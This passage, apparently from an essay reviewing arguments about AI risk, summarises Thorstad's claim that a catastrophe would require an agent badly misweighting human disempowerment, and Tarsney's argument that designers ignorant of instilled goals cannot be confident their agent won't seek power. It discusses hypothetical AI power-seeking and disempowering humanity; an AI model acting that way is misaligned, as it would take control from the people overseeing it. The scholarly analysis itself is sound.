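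The size of the error matters too. An agent that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but harmlessly. Thorstad suggests that, to cause a catastrophe, a misaligned agent might have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss. He doubts that more capable systems will be that badly misaligned, since training exposes them to a wider range of situations. However, his examples of failure come mostly from simple systems, so they are not conclusive evidence of what capable ones will do.

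Tarsney describes an argument that relies less on the random draw. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, and designers can't reliably tell which goal they have instilled, they shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that their agent won't seek it. The argument requires that training and testing leave designers badly informed about what their agent wants, but not that goals actually be random. Tarsney thinks it's unclear whether designers will be so badly informed.
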